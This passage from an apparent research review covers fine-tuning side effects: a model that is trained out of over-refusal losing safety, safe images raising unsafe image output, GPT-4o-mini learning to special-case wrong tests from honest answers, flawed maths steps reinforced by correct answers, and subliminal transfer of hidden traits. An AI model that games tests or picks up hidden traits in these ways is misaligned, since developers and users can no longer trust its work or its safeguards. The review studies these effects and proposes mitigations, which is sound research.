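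A smaller test varied only the size of the correction. The researchers rewrote each of 100 instructions in four ways, producing four sets that Llama-3.1-8B refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time. After training on each set, its harm scores on AdvBench were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. This agrees with the earlier analysis, in which a training step changes the model most when the target is unlikely.

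Wang and colleagues also compared weight changes to see whether these examples moved the model in the same direction as harmful data. The evidence that they did is weak. In the weights where the effects of the rewritten and original instructions differed most, the cosine similarity with one kind of harmful training was 0.13 for the rewritten instructions and 0.04 for the originals. For a second kind, it was 0.23 for the rewritten instructions and 0.20 for the originals.

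The model probably retains information about which requests are harmful. According to *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), models that refuse less after harmless fine-tuning still represent the harmfulness of a request internally, but the link between that representation and refusal weakens.

A developer who tries to cure over-refusal by training a model to answer the harmless prompts it refuses will often meet both conditions for damage, because the corrections are large and real prompts vary too much for a simple shortcut. The rewritten prompts were an extreme case, since a program had optimised them to trigger refusals and the training data contained no refusals of harmful requests. Xue and colleagues kept such refusals in their training data, and their model lost only a little safety. Adding other harmless data protects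 less well. With up to 2,000 ordinary summaries or maths problems alongside the 1,000 rewritten instructions, the harm score still rose to between 1.5 and 2.4.

### Safe pictures that made an image model less safe

An experiment with image models looks like an even stronger case, since the fine-tuning data had nothing to do with safety. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained seven copies of a text-to-image model on datasets that varied in size and in their share of unsafe images. They then fine-tuned each copy on about 3,000 attractive images that four safety classifiers had judged safe. They tested the models on 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of which try to elicit unsafe images.

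| Images in original training | Share unsafe | Unsafe output before | Unsafe output after | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | 8.7 |
| 8 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| 8 million | 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 |
| 8 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.8 |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 29.3% | 7.8 |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 30.2% | 4.0 |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 33.1% | 9.6 |

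Unsafe output rose in all seven, so chance probably doesn't explain it. But the fine-tuning pictures were not corrected versions of unsafe ones, and little evidence suggests that the rise came from similar content. If fine-tuning had brought back unsafe content from the original training, the models trained on the most unsafe images should have changed the most. Among the four models trained on 8 million images, the one trained on no unsafe images changed the most.

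Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the pictures made the models more capable and their images more realistic. A model that draws better also draws unsafe content better when prompted for it, so a classifier is more likely to recognise it. Consistent with this explanation, they also found that a model trained on filtered photographs produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time, compared with 16.6% for one trained on filtered computer-generated pictures. But photographs differ from generated pictures in content as well as realism, so this is only indirect support.

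Damage to the images may account for some of the rise. The fine-tuning went through the small picture set about 1,600 times. When the researchers repeated it on a model with a different text encoder, the images broke down into artefacts that the classifier flagged as unsafe. They therefore ran a version with a twentieth of the steps on two models trained on no unsafe images. Unsafe output still rose by 8.7 and 9.4 points, so artefacts from overlong training cannot explain all of the rise in those models. The researchers ran only the long version on the other six models in the table.

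A general shift in style and ability is therefore more likely than spillover from similar content. Fine-tuning the same models on equally safe but unpolished pictures would help test this. If realism is the cause, unsafe output should rise much less.

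## Can flaws be learned from answers that are all correct?

A model can learn a flaw from training responses that all pass inspection. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in a response, but inspection usually covers only the final answer. The flaw may be in the reasoning before that answer, or in statistical patterns that no reader would notice.

### Honest code from a prompt that encouraged cheating

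Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a function that recognises a test's input and returns the expected output.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner produced this behaviour without training on any examples of it (*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, 2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems along with the tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by adding a special case for the wrong one. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's request, told it to do so if necessary. The model cheated in 28% of its answers.

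The researchers then sampled ten answers to each problem and kept one honest answer if there was any. A judge model screened the answers for special cases, and a manual check found two or three that the judge had missed. This left 146 training examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them without the system prompt and tested it on new problems of the same kind. They also trained comparison models with the prompt left in, and others on cheating answers.

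| Training answers | System prompt during training | Cheating on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Kept | Fell |
| Honest | Removed | Rose significantly |
| Cheating | Kept | Slightly higher than with honest answers and no prompt |
| Cheating | Removed | Highest |

The first two rows make the most informative comparison because both use honest answers and differ only in the training prompt. The third row is harder to interpret because a model that sees cheating only after an instruction to cheat may learn to cheat mainly when told to.

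"Perfect" here means free of cheating, and some of the code was wrong. The researchers published ten randomly chosen training answers. One contains a function that is supposed to count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones, but it returns 1 for [0, 1], which is already sorted.

Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it. They say the effect is almost certainly not why current frontier models cheat.

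### Visible reasoning and hidden traces

Each training answer included the model's reasoning before its code. A judge model classified about 50% of these reasoning passages as mentioning a test case, 32% as stating an intention to pass the tests and 20% as identifying a wrong test. In one example, the task was to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model pointed this out in its reasoning and raised the possibility of adding a condition to get around the wrong tests, then wrote a correct function.

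One explanation for the extra cheating is that the model learned to think about the tests more often. If $r$ stands for the reasoning, the overall rate of cheating is

$$P(\text{cheat}) = \sum_r P(r) \, P(\text{cheat} \mid r)$$

Training on honest answers can lower the second factor for every kind of reasoning and still raise the total, as these invented figures show:

| | Before training | After training |
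|---|---|---|
| Reasoning focuses on the tests | 10% | 50% |
| Cheats after such reasoning | 50% | 30% |
| Cheats after other reasoning | 2% | 1% |
| Cheats overall | 6.8% | 15.5% |

This is similar to the RSA example, where a likelier prefix could make the flawed function more common even as the model became less likely to choose 1024 after that prefix. This may also explain why keeping the system prompt prevented the rise. The prompt already makes the model think about the tests, so training on that reasoning changes little, and the model mainly learns to finish honestly.

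The other explanation is that the cheating prompt left hidden statistical traces in the answers. Such traces normally affect only a student with the same base model as the teacher, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Training without the system prompt increased cheating in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. But all three models cheated more than they did when trained with the prompt.

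So hidden traces cannot be the whole explanation. The differences between models also fit the arithmetic above. If a model had focused on the tests 60% of the time before training, its overall cheating rate would have fallen from 30.8% to 15.5%.

The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, the model that wrote the answers, so hidden traces in the answers may have added to the effect in that model. The researchers had removed cheating code from the data but not suspicious reasoning. Azarbal predicted that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. Training on the code alone would test the role of the visible reasoning more directly, because any remaining effect could not come from that reasoning.

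### Wrong steps in right solutions

Maths solutions can contain a similar flaw. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter model write solutions and trained on those with the right final answer. This was about twice as data-efficient as training on solutions by GPT-4 and Gemini. But when they kept adding solutions to the same problems, test error stopped falling, and on school maths problems it rose.

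One proposed cause is flawed steps that the answer checker does not check. In one problem, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet and receives another $45. The model's solution pointlessly doubles the $100 and says she needs $200, then says she needs $50, and finally gives the correct answer, $5. Fine-tuning on this solution also reinforces the doubling.

To test the explanation, the researchers inserted more of these spurious steps into correct solutions, choosing steps that usually led the model to a wrong answer. Every solution still reached the right answer. The model trained on them did worse than the one that had supplied the steps, and it often wrote more steps of this kind.

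#### Penalising a step

Their remedy estimates how much each step helps or hurts. Let $Q_i$ be the chance of reaching the right answer after step $i$, estimated by sampling several ways of finishing the solution. The step's advantage is

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

If a step that doubles the price lowers the model's chance of success from 80% to 40%, that step has an advantage of −0.4. The method cuts the solution off after its first low-scoring step and uses the fragment as the rejected response in DPO, with a complete correct solution as the preferred one.

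When the fragments came from wrong solutions, this raised the accuracy of the model trained on spurious steps by more than 6%. Ordinary DPO on complete right and wrong solutions did no better than supervised fine-tuning. On harder competition problems, adding fragments from correct solutions lowered the error further, so a bad step can serve as a negative example even when the final answer is right.

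The estimates can fail if the model has learned to recover from a spurious step. The step then appears harmless or even useful, and training reinforces it. In a toy problem, the method also gave no benefit when the starting model had already memorised its training data.

#### Reinforcement learning on final answers

Reinforcement learning also rewards flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer if the reward depends only on the final answer. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a judge model to examine correct maths answers from three models and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. When they trained one model with answer-only rewards, its accuracy improved, but the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

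They found that correct answers with flawed reasoning help early in training, when the model can rarely produce a sound solution. Their method gives a correct answer a reward of 1 if its reasoning is sound and 0 if it is flawed, and gives a wrong answer −1. Training then favours answers that score above their group's average.

| Sound | Flawed but correct | Wrong | Average reward | Effect on flawed answers |
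|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −0.25 | Reinforced |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | +0.50 | Penalised |

The penalty therefore begins only once sound answers outnumber wrong ones. The method reduced flawed reasoning and improved results on maths and science tests.

Some flawed solutions reach the right answer from memory. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied solutions that jump to the right answer without deriving it. When they made the model answer such problems without reasoning, the right answer was among its top 64 guesses 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed solution. They suggest the model had probably memorised many of these answers. Rewarding the whole solution against a rubric written for each problem reduced the jumps by 71%.

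### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

The hardest case is training text that contains no visible flaw. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model through unrelated text. In one experiment, they told the teacher that it loved cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers. A student fine-tuned on the remaining lists became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

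Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, explain that the effect requires the teacher and student to share a base model. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the student has parameters $\theta$ and the teacher has $\theta + \delta$, where $\delta$ is small. On a list of numbers, their outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ contains the gradients of the outputs. If the student learns to match the teacher under a squared-error loss, a small step gives

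$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, J^\top J \delta, \qquad \langle \delta, \Delta\theta \rangle = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The step never moves the student's parameters away from the teacher's, whatever the text is about. This may also strengthen traits that the text does not mention. If the student and teacher have different base models, $\delta$ is not small and the approximation fails. If the teacher gets its trait from a prompt, it has the same weights as the student, so $\delta$ instead stands for a weight change that would imitate the prompt.

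#### How fragile the effect is

Later studies found that the result depends heavily on the training set-up. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a strong preference for wolves. In one set-up, the trained Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it. The effect was strongest with LoRA adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they updated all the weights.

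However, LoRA may not be the root cause. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that the effect was usually absent when they updated all the weights, but they could produce it by adding a penalty that limited how far the model adapted. A developer who limits the size of an update to avoid side effects could therefore strengthen this effect. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is hard to say how much these results apply to the cheating experiment.

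The hidden signal also seems to carry simple ideas better than complex ones. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard method worked well in only one of four models, and it failed to pass on a statement such as "AI is superior to humans". Amjith and colleagues found that students of a cat-hating teacher named a cat as an animal they loved 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. Students did, however, pick up the difference between loving and hating the colour crimson.

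### Negatives that reach the flaw

Penalising wrong final answers cannot correct flawed reasoning that leads to a right answer. If every sampled answer passes the checker, they all get the same reward, and a method such as GRPO provides no training signal.

A preference pair can have the same problem. Suppose the same reasoning about getting around the tests comes before both an honest program and a cheating one. This shared prefix cancels in DPO, so training on the pair does not directly make such reasoning rarer, though it can still reduce the cheating that follows. In the invented example, if the cheating rate after test-focused reasoning fell from 30% to 5%, the overall rate would fall from 15.5% to 3%. But the model would still think about the tests as often, which could lead to cheating on other kinds of task.

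To change the reasoning itself, a developer could pair straightforward reasoning with test-focused reasoning and follow both with the same honest code, so that the two versions differ only in the reasoning. The model might learn to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning, so the developer should also measure how often it cheats.

When a trait is carried by hidden traces in the answers, there is no specific phrase to penalise. Penalising the trait itself, such as naming wolves as a favourite animal, works only if the developer knows what to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that a related trait can sometimes increase more than the teacher's own trait, so even a developer who knows the teacher's trait could penalise the wrong one.

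Leaving certain tokens out of the loss is more promising. Amjith and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the transfer depends on the few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens, and that masking those positions mostly removed the effect.

The developer could try the same idea on the cheating experiment, since they know which prompt produced the answers. Comparing the model's predictions with and without that prompt would show which tokens the prompt had influenced. Masking those tokens might remove both the suspicious reasoning and any hidden traces. The developer could also have a model with a different base write the training answers, but this would protect only against the hidden traces, since the visible reasoning also affected other models.
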